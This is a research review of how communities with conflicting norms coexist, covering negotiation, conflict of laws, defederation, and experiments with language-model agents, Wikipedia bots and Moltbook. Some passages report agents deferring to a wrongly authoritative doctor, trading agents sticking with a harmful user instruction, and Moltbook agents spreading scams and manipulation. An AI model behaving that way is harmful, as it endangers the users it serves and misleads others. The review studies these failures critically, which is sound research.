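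Politicians on both sides made similar points in interviews in 2006. Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas leader, said that if Israel apologised for the Palestinians' tragedy in 1948, they could talk about negotiating over the right of return. Isaac Ben Israel, a former Israeli general, said that Israel could deal with Hamas once it felt that Hamas recognised Israel's right to exist as a Jewish state.

This marks a boundary between disagreements that people can trade over and those that lead to deadlock. The boundary depends on how people respond to a better offer, not simply on whether they dislike the compromise, since both groups did. If opposition falls as the payment rises, both sides may accept at some price, but if opposition rises with the payment, bargaining over the price pushes them further apart. A negotiating system that answered every refusal with more money could therefore turn a dispute over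 a sacred spring into a feud.

The experiments were limited because participants were reacting to imaginary deals and the researchers did not test a wide range of payments. Earlier laboratory experiments, mostly with North American undergraduates, had suggested that people give up supposedly sacred values when keeping them requires a large enough sacrifice. But Ginges and colleagues asked about issues central to their participants' lives, which makes their results more relevant to serious conflicts.

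Atran and Axelrod also interviewed leaders in this conflict for *Reframing Sacred Values*, and they argue that how negotiators frame such issues can help overcome a deadlock. *What Sustains Wars* similarly warns that trying to buy off committed fighters could well backfire. Parties can therefore still negotiate when sacred values are involved, but they may have to settle questions of recognition before they discuss money.

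### Deciding whose rules apply

Courts often have to choose between two communities' rules. When a case crosses a border, a body of law called conflict of laws determines which court can hear it, whose law that court applies, and whether courts elsewhere will honour the judgment.

In the 1970s, a Dutch plant nursery that watered its plants from the Rhine sued a French potash mine for discharging salt into the river. In *Bier v Mines de Potasse d'Alsace* (1976), the European Court of Justice ruled that the nursery could sue either in France, where the mine discharged the salt, or in the Netherlands, where the damage occurred. Under a later EU regulation, Rome II, the law of the country where the damage occurs normally applies to such pollution, but the injured party can instead choose the law of the country where the polluter acted.

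France and the Netherlands only had to agree on how to decide which country's standard applied, not on how clean a river should be. The two irrigation districts could likewise agree, for example, that damage to a district's fields is always judged by that district's norms. That rule would settle in advance what counted as a breach for each system.

This works only while each side is willing to apply the other's rules. Courts generally refuse to apply a foreign law that violates the basic principles of their own legal system. They rarely use this exception, but Paul Finkelman's *An Imperfect Union* (1981) traces how its use grew in American cases about slavery. Many northern states had allowed slaveholders to travel through with enslaved people, and northern courts had respected those people's status under southern law. In *Commonwealth v. Aves* (1836), the highest court in Massachusetts held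 that a girl whose owner had brought her from New Orleans was free. Other northern states also stopped recognising slavery in the following decades.

Some southern courts in turn refused to recognise freedom granted in the North. In *Mitchell v. Wells* (1859), Mississippi's highest court refused to let Nancy Wells inherit what her father had left her, although he had freed her in Ohio. Both regions had courts and had long respected each other's laws, but this practice broke down over slavery, on which neither would give way. Refusing to recognise slavery was right, so such a breakdown is not always worse than continued cooperation.

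### Cutting ties in federated networks

Communities can also stop dealing with each other. In a federated social network such as Mastodon, each server has its own administrators and rules, but people on different servers can follow and reply to each other. Administrators who object to another server's conduct can block that server, which users call defederation. Many servers blocked Gab, a network popular with the far right, when it moved to Mastodon's software in 2019. Gab's users kept their own network but could no longer reach people on those servers.

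Carl Colglazier, Nathan TeBlunthuis and Aaron Shaw measured the effects of such blocks in *The Effects of Group Sanctions on Participation and Toxicity* (2024). They compared affected accounts with similar accounts elsewhere, before and after each block. Accounts on the blocked servers became less active, while accounts on the blocking servers did not. The blocks ended unwanted contact, but the researchers found no evidence that they changed how toxic people's messages were on either side.

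Studies of Reddit, where the company can close whole communities, found more change. *You Can't Stay Here* (2017), by Eshwar Chandrasekharan and colleagues, examined Reddit's 2015 ban on two hateful forums. Many of the forums' users left the site, and those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%. The forums they moved to did not become noticeably more hateful. But when Reddit restricted a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, members set up their own website, which Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2021). The website was less active than the old forum, but its users showed more signs of toxicity and radicalisation.

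Separation lowered hostility in one case, moved some of it elsewhere in another, and had no clear effect on it in the federated networks. None of these studies measured conflict between communities directly, and toxic language is only a rough proxy for it. The results suggest that separation is a sanction a community can impose with little harm to itself if it can do without the other side. The blocking servers lost no measurable activity, so they had little reason to compromise.

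Blocks also affect people who did nothing wrong. *Exploring Content Moderation in the Decentralised Web* (2021), a study of servers running Pleroma software, found that most users of rejected servers had not posted harmful material. They lost contact with people elsewhere because of what others on their server had posted.

### What may not carry over to AI systems

Human communities enforce their norms on people who dislike being fined or shunned. An AI system does not pay a fine, and excluding it may not affect its operator if the operator can start another copy. Penalties that rise with the seriousness of the offence would therefore have to fall on the people or companies responsible for the system, who may be far from the community it harmed.

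Hadfield (2025), in *Alignment is social*, argues that punishment also shows newcomers, potentially including AI systems, what a group's norms are. She expects AI systems to need digital institutions to find out what a community's rules require. A system could then learn from sanctions without suffering from them. But a system that knows a community forbids something won't treat that as a reason to comply unless its developers have made it do so.

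Copying also makes boundaries harder to maintain. An acequia can limit the number of users because its members and their land are known. If every AI agent counted as a member, a farmer could claim more water by running more agents, so the districts would have to assign rights to people or organisations instead. A server that blocks a hostile system has a similar problem, because the system's operator can bring it back under another name.

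The speed of AI systems could help with monitoring, since software can record every gate opening and compare it with the agreed schedule. But it would make disputes harder to handle. Farmers on an acequia can argue before much water is misdirected, while two automated systems might retaliate against each other hundreds of times before a court could meet. The districts would probably need a rule that halts retaliation automatically while people investigate. Boer and Sileno point out that the design of a distributed AI system already determines who can see the evidence, who has to prove a claim and who can contest a decision. The engineers who connect the two districts' systems would therefore be setting some of the rules for resolving disputes, even if they didn't realise it.

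AI could also upset a balance of power that depends on people needing each other. *Coping with Asymmetries in the Commons* (1993), by Elinor Ostrom and Roy Gardner, examines irrigation systems in Nepal, where farmers near the head of a canal can take water before those further down. Where the dams were simple and needed constant repair, the farmers at the head relied on the others' labour, so they had a reason to leave them enough water. Farmers tended to share water less equally in systems with permanent dams, which needed less labour. Automation could have the same effect if it let one irrigation district run the gates without the other's help.

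Blocking a server keeps out its posts, but blocking another district's scheduling system does not stop that district from taking water. Cutting ties can also harm people who have no part in the dispute. If a hospital's system refused to deal with an insurer's system because of its norms, for example, patients might have to pay for treatment that their insurance covers.

Symbolic concessions may be the hardest remedy to automate. The hypothetical apology mattered to Palestinian participants because it would have come from Israel. If a scheduling system drained a sacred spring and then generated an apology, the community would probably want to hear from the people who ran the system.

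## Experiments with language-model agents that hold different norms

The dispute between fishing communities at Chilika Lake turned violent when they had no accessible place to settle it. Huang and colleagues tested whether AI agents with different norms also do better with outside help. Their festival negotiation is a small experiment, but it is the most direct one so far on whether such agents can reach an agreement.

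### Planning one festival under three sets of norms

Three language-model agents had to produce a single plan for a cultural festival. The researchers prompted one agent to represent an East Asian community, one a South Asian religious community and one a modern Western community. Each agent took firm positions on how to run the day.

| | East Asian agent | South Asian religious agent | Modern Western agent |
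|---|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Collective honour and harmony | Sanctity and purity | Individual rights and safety |
| Midday | A large performance | Complete silence | No stated demand |
| Footwear | No stated demand | Off in sacred areas | On, for safety |
| Food | Banquet at round tables | Strictly vegetarian food, kept separate | Buffet |
| Recording and sharing | Freely allowed | No stated demand | Only with consent |

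In each of ten rounds, the three agents saw the current draft and responded at the same time. A fourth agent then summarised their positions, listed the conflicts and scored the state of the plan from 0 to 10, with 8 counting as agreement. In only one of the two conditions, the researchers also prompted the fourth agent to propose compromises. They ran each condition three times.

Without proposed compromises, only one of the three runs reached 8, intermittently between rounds seven and ten. The other two stayed near 5. In one run, the East Asian agent moved its performance from noon to 11 a.m., but the religious agent insisted that silence at midday was a "spiritual necessity", and the concession did not lead to a stable plan.

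When compromises were proposed, all three runs improved sharply by the second or third round, passed 8 and then mostly scored between 9 and 10. The proposals were attempts to find another way to protect what each norm protected. For example, special flooring and barriers could make the site safe enough for people to take off their shoes. This differs from paying people to give up a rule, which made those with sacred values angrier.

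The result is encouraging, but three runs per condition are very few. Four of the six runs reached agreement, including all three with mediation. If mediation had no effect, the probability that those four would include all three mediated runs would still be 0.2 (Fisher's exact test, one-sided). Even if every mediated run and no unmediated run had reached agreement, the probability would have been 0.05. With six runs per condition and the same success rates, it would have been about 0.03.

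More seriously, the agent that proposed the compromises also scored the agreement. After suggesting special flooring, it might rate the resulting plan highly even if the other agents had hardly changed their positions. A separate scorer that did not know which condition it was judging would have removed this doubt.

Huang and colleagues describe the unmediated agents as deadlocked over sacred values. But on their own scale, a score near 5 means that the agents agreed on a fragile plan and still had grievances, so even the unmediated agents may have been compatible.

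The experiment also lacks a comparison group of agents with matching norms. Three agents that reply simultaneously, with nobody in charge, might struggle to plan a complicated event even if they agreed about shoes and silence. In another experiment by the same researchers, three agents with identical jobs and goals shared a computer processor. It was cheap to use for 20 hours, but the three jobs needed 30 hours in total. An agent that finished a stage of its job could move another agent to the front of the queue. When moving another agent was free, the first and third agents tended to promote each other, and the second could not finish its job. Scarcity and the rules of the queue were enough to put one agent at a disadvantage without any difference in norms.

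### The influence of a mediator

If mediation works, whoever designs the mediator could strongly influence the result. Huang and colleagues did not test a biased mediator, but two of their other experiments suggest that agents give way easily to authority and majorities.

In one experiment, five agents worked on a medical case in sequence. The second gave the correct treatment plan, and the third, playing a senior doctor, recommended a wrong one. The final plan was correct in all ten runs when the later agents' prompts did not mention the doctor's standing. It was wrong in all ten runs when their prompts described the doctor as highly experienced, even though those prompts also warned that authorities can be mistaken.

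In the other experiment, a moderator chose between two ways to fix a faulty phone after hearing from ten agents. In eight runs, the researchers told the moderator to start out favouring one plan while seven of the ten agents favoured the other. The moderator chose the majority's plan in seven of them. The majority was right in some of the runs, so changing sides was not always a mistake. But a mediator between one large community and several small ones could come to favour the large one in the same way, especially if the large community sends more agents.

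The irrigation districts would therefore want to know who wrote the mediator's instructions and whether the mediator counts districts or agents. They could also let it propose schedules but not declare that the districts have agreed.

### Whether diverse values help a group

The festival agents started with a fixed set of differences. Other researchers have varied the mix of values in a group and measured how the group behaves. They usually draw on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which distinguishes values such as benevolence, tradition and security.

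*On the Dynamics of Multi-Agent LLM Communities Driven by Value Diversity* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, December 2025) describes communities of different sizes whose agents held values from Schwartz's theory. The agents interacted freely and formed a constitution for their community. Their values were more stable in the more diverse communities, which suggests that an agent can deal with others unlike itself without losing its own values. But agents with stable values can be either cooperative or stubborn, so the result does not show that diverse communities have less conflict.

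Which values the agents hold also matters. *Human Values Matter* (2026) strengthened or removed one Schwartz value at a time in every agent of a simulated community, then tracked the community's population. Communities were more stable with benevolence than without it. Tradition had the opposite effect, and removing it produced a brief boom before the population settled. The effect of changing the share of agents that held a value also depended on the value. The simulation may leave out the benefits of tradition, so these results don't show that real communities should give up their traditions. But they suggest that the number of values in a group will not predict how well it does.

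Diversity can also widen the range of reasons agents consider. In *NomicLaw* (2025), agents proposed rules for legal dilemmas, justified them and voted. Groups whose agents all ran on the same model relied mostly on justice and the rule of law, while groups with a mix of models gave more weight to risk, autonomy and the collective good. Agents in mixed groups also changed their reasons more between proposing and voting; those in uniform groups largely kept theirs. It is hard to tell from the themes of their reasoning alone whether the agents that changed were open-minded or inconsistent.

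Wu and Ito argue in *The Hidden Strength of Disagreement* that agents can adapt better to a changing environment if they exchange information but still decide for themselves. Some remaining disagreement lets the group try more strategies and cope with shocks. The benefit comes from partial diversity, and it depends on the task. For example, two irrigation districts might learn something from trying different crops, but they cannot usefully try different schedules for the same gate on the same day.

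### How different the agents really are

These experiments assume that agents given different values will behave differently. In *Beyond Alignment*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much such agents differ. They tested 18 models, using system prompts to give each agent one of 19 cultural identities, such as Brazilian or Nigerian. The agents answered 223 questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of people's beliefs.

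They calculated the distance between two agents as follows. If *x*ₖ and *y*ₖ are the agents' answers to question *k*, and Δₖ is the largest possible gap between two answers to it, then

distance = 100 × √Σ(*x*ₖ − *y*ₖ)² / √ΣΔₖ²

A group's diversity score is the average distance over all pairs of agents. If every question had four ordered options, two agents one step apart on every question would score 33.

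The main test used agents for Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand. The most common human answers in those countries had a diversity score of 44.07. When all five agents ran on the same model, none of the 18 models reached that level. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest with 36.12, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28.44 and GPT-5.4 scored 25.06. Newer models were not generally more diverse than older ones. Some of the diversity came from random variation in the models' answers, so the scores probably overstate the differences due to the assigned cultures.

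Agents in a group can also each resemble their own culture fairly well but be too similar to each other. Across the 18 models, diversity was almost uncorrelated with how closely the agents matched their cultures' answers (−0.12). Testing each community's system separately against its own members would therefore not reveal whether the systems had become too similar.

Giving the five agents different models helped a little. Xu and colleagues checked all 1.89 million ways to assign the 18 models to the five cultures. The most diverse combination beat the best single model by 1.65 points but was still well short of the human score.

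Agents became more alike when each saw the others' answers to a question before giving its own. Diversity fell in every system the researchers tested, by 1.27 points on average, and no system had recovered its original diversity after five rounds. Agents also moved slightly closer to their own culture's answers. The loss of diversity seems to conflict with the stable values in the December 2025 study, but agents in that study talked freely with their neighbours. Seeing four other answers to the same multiple-choice question influences an agent much more directly.

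The loss of diversity could affect joint decisions. Xu and colleagues asked groups of five agents to choose public projects, with each agent voting for four of 13 projects. The least diverse group concentrated its votes on a few kinds of project, while the most diverse group supported a much wider range. The groups also represented different countries, so the researchers do not claim that diversity alone caused the difference.

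This convergence makes agreement easier, because the agents hold milder versions of their communities' norms, but the communities may not accept what their agents agree to. If a festival agent gives up the midday silence more readily than the worshippers would, its concession only postpones the conflict until the worshippers see the plan.

### Learning an unfamiliar community's norms

Agents would need less mediation if they could learn each other's norms as they went along. Newcomers struggled to do this in the debate experiment by Wynn and colleagues, where the residents shared their reasoning only with newcomers that followed an unexplained rule. The 48 rules included writing more than 400 words, putting an invented word in a fixed place and repeating a word a certain number of times. The two residents ran on GPT-5 nano and the newcomer on a small model, Gemma 3 4B. The better a newcomer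 followed the rule, the more exam questions it answered correctly.

To help the newcomer, the researchers had added a separate component, which edited its messages before it sent them. They tried several designs:

- One rewrote the message to resemble the residents' messages, without trying to state a rule.
- One wrote down a rule that seemed to explain the residents' messages, then applied it.
- One kept track of what each resident seemed to believe the rule was.
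- One compared messages that complied with messages that the residents had refused to answer.

None of the designs was reliable. A design that handled a required opening phrase might still do badly with a rule about length, and success also depended on which model ran the component.

The next test examined whether the newcomer understood which behaviours the residents enforced. Each resident also had its own habits, which others could leave out without being punished. In one case the enforced rule was to include a certain symbol, while the habits were a triangle, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". The component's written description of the norm listed all four as compulsory. It also included invented purposes for them, such as using triangles to mark secondary points in lists.

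The better an agent followed the real rule, the more of these habits it copied. Agents designed to take the refusals into account copied somewhat fewer, but they still copied some.

This alone does not prove that the agents misunderstood the rule. A cautious newcomer may as well copy everything if copying has no downside. Wynn and colleagues therefore gave copying a downside by limiting the newcomer's answers to 200 words and giving the residents wasteful habits, such as writing a sonnet before answering. Both the newcomer and its added component were given the limit.

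Accuracy and compliance with the real rule both fell steeply for nearly all the models and designs, although a newcomer that understood the rule should have dropped the sonnet and kept the required symbol. Both fell by more than half with Gemma 4 31B, the model that had done best at running the component. Preschool children do better on similar tests. They often copy pointless actions because they take them to be norms, but they copy fewer of them when copying has a downside.

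The experiment tests only one newcomer at a time, in a community whose rule never changes. The newcomer and the residents are all small models, so a stronger newcomer might do better. Real communities often answer questions about their rules, which would have made this task trivial, so the results are most relevant to norms that members enforce but do not explain.

Confusing a habit with a rule could cause trouble in a negotiation even if both sides mean well. Suppose the first irrigation district's system detects that the second district never releases water on Friday mornings. This might be a religious rule, or the engineer might start late on Fridays. A system that treats every regularity as a norm will give up water unnecessarily. It may also fail to identify which of the other district's demands it can't ignore without ending the cooperation. Asking the second district would settle whether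 the Friday pattern is a rule, as long as the district answers honestly.

### How conventions form among language models

Researchers have also studied how agents form a shared convention when none of them starts out knowing one. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, used the naming game, a standard model of how a group settles on a shared word. Two agents meet and each picks a word from a short list at the same time. They gain points if the words match and lose points if they differ. A language model chooses each agent's word using a record of that agent's last few meetings. Nobody tells the agents to agree as a group or that a larger group exists.

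The populations still settled on shared conventions. Some came to prefer one word even though individual agents, asked separately, had shown no preference for it. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026) found that interaction can also strengthen or reverse individual preferences, and that these effects vary with the number of agents in unexpected ways. A community that tested one copy of its system, or even ten together, might therefore fail to predict what a thousand would do.

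Ashery and colleagues then added committed agents, which always used the same alternative word. In comparable experiments with people, a committed group could overturn an established convention once it made up about 25% of the population. Among language-model agents, the share needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model.

In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found that the critical share also depends heavily on which convention is replacing which. They studied populations based on four open-weight models: Qwen2.5-7B, Phi-4, Llama-3.2-3B and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. In the DeepSeek population, 3% of agents could shift the others from one label to another, but the reverse change took more than 63%. For a different pair of labels, the figures were 21% and 29%. Some conventions collapsed without any committed agents, and some changes were impossible however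 large the committed group was.

No label earned a higher reward than any other. The differences came from tendencies in the language models, which interaction between agents amplified. So a community's convention might withstand one neighbour's alternative but give way to another's, for reasons that none of them knows about. In the canal example's models, how well a convention survived depended on what a group gained from it. With language-model agents, arbitrary preferences in the underlying model may also matter.

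A convention that resists direct replacement may still give way if the population first adopts an intermediate one. Flint and colleagues found that fewer than one in ten routes through a single intermediate needed a smaller total committed share than the direct change, but a few allowed changes that no committed group could achieve directly. Merely making a third option available sometimes lowered the barrier too, especially for the hardest changes. Testing only direct challenges can therefore make a population look safer than it is.

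### Who meets whom

In most of these experiments, any agent could meet any other. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) placed agents on networks that limited their contacts. They measured how often four models chose each of two words given each possible memory of recent meetings, and used those probabilities to simulate up to 100,000 agents. The table shows the median share of committed agents that could overturn a convention when placed at random in a population of 10,000. The preferred convention is the one the population tends to choose when all agents can meet.

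| Model | Preferred convention, everyone can meet | Preferred convention, four fixed contacts each | Other convention, everyone can meet | Other convention, four fixed contacts each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.6% | 12.2% | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.7% | 30.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 43.5% | 42.2% | 23.0% | 7.0% |
| Phi-4 | 28.8% | 12.8% | 26.2% | 10.2% |

Limiting contacts made most conventions easier to overturn, but it made Llama's preferred conventions harder to overturn. How well connected the committed agents were also mattered. On the most uneven network, where a few agents had many contacts and most had few, the median critical share was 3% when the committed agents were the best connected, 16% when their positions were random and 35% when they were the least connected. Having many contacts therefore helps a committed minority, much as mobility did in the simulations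 by Shymanski and colleagues.

Agents with only a few fixed partners could also settle on a word with them early in a simulation, while the wider population was still divided. When the researchers reshuffled everyone's partners before each meeting, this early advantage disappeared and the whole population usually reached consensus sooner. On the sparsest network, consensus could take about 12 times as long as when everybody mixed.

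This gives some support to the idea that communities can keep their own conventions if they mostly deal with their own members. But the local agreements usually only delayed a common convention. Fixed contacts had the opposite effect on Llama agents choosing between "young" and "old", which always reached consensus when each agent had four fixed partners but never did when everybody mixed. Agents in the mixed population kept meeting others that used the other word, so their lasting division was not peaceful coexistence either.

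These studies are better evidence about how one community's convention can change than about how two communities coexist. The agents in each population run on the same model, the words they choose between are equally good, and no agent has a moral reason to prefer one. No population starts as two groups that have separate conventions and then have to trade with each other. Flint and colleagues note that mixing models or replacing them could change which conventions are vulnerable.

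### From prompted personas to communities' own systems

A prompt saying "represent a South Asian religious community" may produce a stereotype. The festival agents stood for many millions of people who disagree among themselves about food, photography and religion. Their prompts turned a few contrasting customs into firm demands, which could exaggerate conflict. A real temple committee might already have a procedure for moving a ceremony, or members who would happily attend the performance.

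Experiments with personas can also understate conflict. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) bases its agents on real respondents to the World Values Survey and tests whether they adopt their assigned values at all, and whether they keep them through repeated interaction. As the title suggests, the problems begin before the agents have had time to drift. The hospital agents of Chaki and colleagues also followed their ethical frameworks only loosely. If two agents never adopted different norms, their agreement is weak evidence that those norms are compatible.

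But how much a real system differs from a persona depends on how the community builds it. Many communities will only write a prompt, which produces a system technically much like a festival agent. The main difference is that the community writes the prompt and can correct it when the system misrepresents them. A system fine-tuned on years of a community's decisions differs much more from a persona, and may be better at telling a firm rule from a preference.

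Prompts can also make a system more rigid than its owners would want. In 12 runs of a trading experiment by Huang and colleagues, a user gave the agents a mistaken instruction, such as never to sell, or wrongly told them that a company was about to be acquired. The agents were supposed to put protecting the user's money ahead of following the instruction, but they changed course early in only one run as the news turned against the user's plan. An irrigation district that wrote its water rules into a prompt in a wet year could have the same problem in a drought.

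Real systems are also accountable to people who can reject their agreements. The agent that moved the festival performance to 11 a.m. did not have to explain the change to performers who had booked for noon, and the festival agents gained or lost nothing when the plan succeeded or failed. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that a valid society of agents needs members with their own objectives, shared rules, real autonomy, and enough scale and complexity to produce patterns that no individual agent's behaviour explains. They find that existing experiments have some of these properties but never all. A negotiation between two districts would need separate objectives and rules that somebody enforces, but it would not need thousands of agents.

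Experiments with personas are most useful for comparing procedures. If the same agents with the same prompts do better with one kind of mediator than another, that difference may carry over to real systems even if the overall rate of agreement does not. Researchers could cheaply repeat the festival experiment with dozens of runs, an independent scorer and a comparison group whose members share the same norms. They could then replace the personas with systems written or trained by real communities, and ask those communities whether they would accept the resulting plans.

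## Observations of deployed systems built by different groups

Automated systems built by different people already share some online spaces, so researchers can observe them without assigning personas to agents. The longest record comes from Wikipedia, where volunteers run bots that edit articles automatically. Each volunteer writes a bot for particular jobs, and each language edition has its own rules about what articles should look like.

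### The bots that seemed to fight

In *Even Good Bots Fight* (2016), Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues studied every edit to 13 language editions of Wikipedia from 2001 to 2010. They counted reverts, in which one editor undoes another's change by restoring an earlier version of the page. On English Wikipedia, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times over the ten years, compared with 3 for humans. German bots averaged 24 and Portuguese bots 185. Some pairs of bots kept undoing each other's work for years.

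The gap between German and Portuguese bots disappeared once the researchers allowed for how much more the Portuguese bots edited. Reverts made up a smaller share of bots' edits than of humans'. Most of the disagreement came from bots that maintained the links between language editions, such as the link from the English article on Japan to the French one. Tsvetkova and colleagues suggested that these bots lacked coordination because the editions had slightly different naming rules. If so, these conflicts arose from differences between communities' conventions.

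In *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, Geiger and Halfaker (2017) checked what the bots were actually doing. In one case, a human editor changed the dash in the title of the article on relations between Japan and the United States, and a bot updated an old address to lead to the new title. Seven months later, another human editor changed the title back, and a second bot updated the address again. This second update counts as a revert because it restored an earlier version of a page, but both bots were running the same code to do the same job, and the disagreement was only between the human editors.

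Geiger and Halfaker collected 561,936 cases in which one bot reverted another in articles across seven language editions of Wikipedia. In 93.9% of cases, the reverted bot never reverted the other bot back on the same page. Half of the reverts came more than 62 days after the original edit. Maintaining links and redirects accounted for 95.8% of the reverts. Geiger and Halfaker estimate that about 0.5% of the reverts, and at most 4%, were real conflicts, in which bots with opposing instructions contested an article's content.

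Tsvetkova and colleagues found that bots return each other's reverts more evenly than humans do. This is compatible with Geiger and Halfaker's finding, because Tsvetkova and colleagues followed each pair of bots over time, while Geiger and Halfaker looked for exchanges on a single page. Two bots that tidy links can undo each other's edits on many pages without going back and forth on any one of them.

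Counting clashes between bots can overstate conflict. In March 2013, a bot called Addbot removed other bots' work 146,614 times in 20 days. Wikipedia had moved the links between languages to a central database, and many language communities had approved Addbot's plan to delete the old copies. Tsvetkova and colleagues think the clashes they had counted ended with that move.

The lower estimate also has weaknesses. Geiger and Halfaker classified reverts mostly by the short descriptions that bots attach to their edits, and a faulty bot's description can be wrong. In their final count, 1,722 of the 1,732 reverts identified as parts of fights were on English Wikipedia, the edition they know best, so they may have missed fights in other editions. Halfaker also worked for the foundation that runs Wikipedia. But the 4% limit would hold even if every revert they could not classify were part of a conflict,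 so conflicts were rare even on a harsh reading.

### When the bots really disagreed

Many of the real conflicts between bots were accidental. In 2016, a Wikipedia bot called CyberBot II was supposed to add archived copies to dead references, but a bug made it delete part of each reference instead. Another bot, AnomieBOT, kept repairing the damage. The two bots reverted each other 396 times on 15 pages, although their developers agreed about what the articles should contain.

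One dispute did involve two groups with different norms. Volunteers who worked on mathematics articles used Mathbot to maintain an index of everything in their field, including pages that only redirect readers or list several meanings of a word. Other volunteers ran bots that enforced a general guideline against linking to such pages. Those bots changed the links in the index, and Mathbot restored them the next time it ran.

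Mathbot's developer asked the other group to make an exception, and they refused. The argument moved from the developer's discussion page to a wider one, and then to a poll that included outsiders. After two months and 17,500 words, the two sides agreed that Mathbot would follow the guideline in the encyclopedia's main section and keep a separate index in the mathematicians' workspace. The settlement applied each norm in a separate area, much as conflict of laws does, and neither group had to adopt the other's view of a useful index.

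Wikipedia had institutions that made such a settlement likely. On the English edition, a standing committee must approve a bot before it can edit articles, its operator has to answer complaints, and any administrator can block it. Geiger and Halfaker found no bot conflict that Wikipedians had not already noticed and resolved, although one conflict between two bots, over the format of links, lasted more than two years. The operators were also all trying to write the same encyclopedia, and anyone can restore a damaged page with almost no effort. Two irrigation districts have less in common, and they cannot recover water that has flowed to the sea.

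Wikipedia's bots are also much simpler than language-model agents. Lee and colleagues argue that agents with little autonomy, such as trading programs that rigidly follow a firm's strategy, form at most a society of their operators. The same seems true of Wikipedia's bots, because when two of them clashed, people discussed the problem and changed the code.

### Norm enforcement on Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for language-model agents, opened in late January 2026. It resembles Reddit, with communities devoted to particular topics, but only AI agents are supposed to post, comment and vote. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes a homepage that advertised more than 2.8 million agents. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) found that only about 121,000 posted anything in the first 40 days.

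Researchers disagree about whether these agents enforced norms. In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) examined 39,026 early posts and found that 18.4% contained language telling other agents to do something. These posts drew a higher proportion of warnings than other posts, and insults were rare in both groups. However, the researchers identified instructions and warnings by keywords, so a post could count as an instruction because it contained "use", and a reply could count as enforcement because it contained "risky". They also had only 5,712 comments.

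An outbreak of spam provided a better test. On 9 February, agents published 356,389 posts, 96% of the day's total, that carried out operations in mbc-20, a token-trading system native to Moltbook. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked at 160 communities unrelated to tokens, 47 of which received such posts. They found 886 posts discussing the tokens in these communities, 305 of them complaints. Complaints also appeared in half of the communities that discussed the tokens but received no spam. Feng and colleagues interpret this as enforcement across community boundaries.

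That interpretation may be too generous. One of the quoted complaints is about the agent's own feed, and an agent can object to a cluttered feed without defending another community's rules. There were also few complaints compared with the nearly 600,000 token posts in the data.

Agents almost never responded with anything but words. Only 1,084 of 6.7 million comments received a downvote, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found no evidence that agents enforced community norms. Moltbook's operators then told agents not to promote cryptocurrency in the largest community, and the number of posts promoting it there fell by 83%. But these posts' share of the community's total fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, so total posting there must have dropped by about 80%, and the ban probably explains little of the change. A hard limit on what new agents could do in their first 24 hours had a clearer effect, cutting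 their average number of actions in that period from 32.9 to 4.0.

### Groups and hostility on Moltbook

Feng and colleagues found recurring patterns of posts, which they describe as community norms, in 130 of the 189 communities they analysed. A language model read ten typical posts from each cluster and judged whether the cluster showed a clear norm. This method can find a shared habit, but it cannot show that members expect others to follow it. The newcomer agents in the debate experiment by Wynn and colleagues similarly mistook habits for rules.

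Zerhoudi and colleagues tested whether communities kept to their subjects and found that only 12 of the 863 with enough posts had a clear focus. The travel community contained no posts about travel. Almost 98% of agents never posted in a community that matched their own profile, and only 3.3% of the pairs that interacted did so in both directions. The two studies don't contradict each other, because a community can have a typical style of post without having a subject or lasting relationships. But these communities had little in common with a temple committee or an irrigation district.

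Whether Moltbook was peaceful depends on the measure. Zerhoudi and colleagues used a classifier to label how each comment related to the message it answered. The classifier labelled only 0.01% of these relations as conflicts, but it found no logical connection in almost two thirds of cases. Feng and colleagues also found little open antagonism, and most hostile comments received no reply. But after a hostile post, the share of hostile comments rose from 3.6% to 13.7%.

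But Zerhoudi and colleagues also labelled 27.6% of posts and comments as toxic, manipulative or malicious. Most of these were manipulative rhetoric or malicious content such as scams, not insults. Ten accounts produced about a fifth of this material, and other agents gave those accounts 368 upvotes for every downvote. The labels are approximate because the researchers extended them automatically from a sample that humans had checked, but they suggest that counting arguments can miss a lot of harm when nobody argues back. Counting reverts on Wikipedia had the opposite fault of overstating conflict.

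The agents also seldom discussed matters that divide human communities. Only 0.3% of posts and comments were about politics, but about 36% of those contained harassment, insults or hate speech, compared with 3% of all posts and comments. The low level of open conflict may therefore reflect the choice of subjects more than the agents' ability to live with different values.

### How far people steered the agents

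Nobody knows how many Moltbook agents shared a base model. Only 1.5% named a model in their profile, and 89% of those named Claude. The other 98.5% might have used a very different mix of models. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the agents' flattering tone and uniform vocabulary stayed the same no matter how Moltbook changed its instructions, and they attribute this to the underlying models. This fits Xu and colleagues' finding that agents with different assigned cultures remain more alike than people from those cultures.

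People influenced the agents in several ways. Many agents ran on OpenClaw, a program that keeps an agent working on its owner's computer. Once the owner installed Moltbook's instructions, the agent downloaded a checklist from Moltbook every 30 minutes and followed it. Advice elsewhere in Moltbook's documents, such as to upvote good posts, had little effect until Moltbook's operators added it to the checklist.

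Owners can also give an agent rules of conduct. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers gave one agent rules to avoid controversial positions, disengage when another agent challenged it, and do nothing when in doubt. Such an agent would look peaceful in any count of conflicts. According to Feng and colleagues, a study by Ning Li used the timing of agents' activity to detect human influence and concluded that people had started many of Moltbook's viral events.

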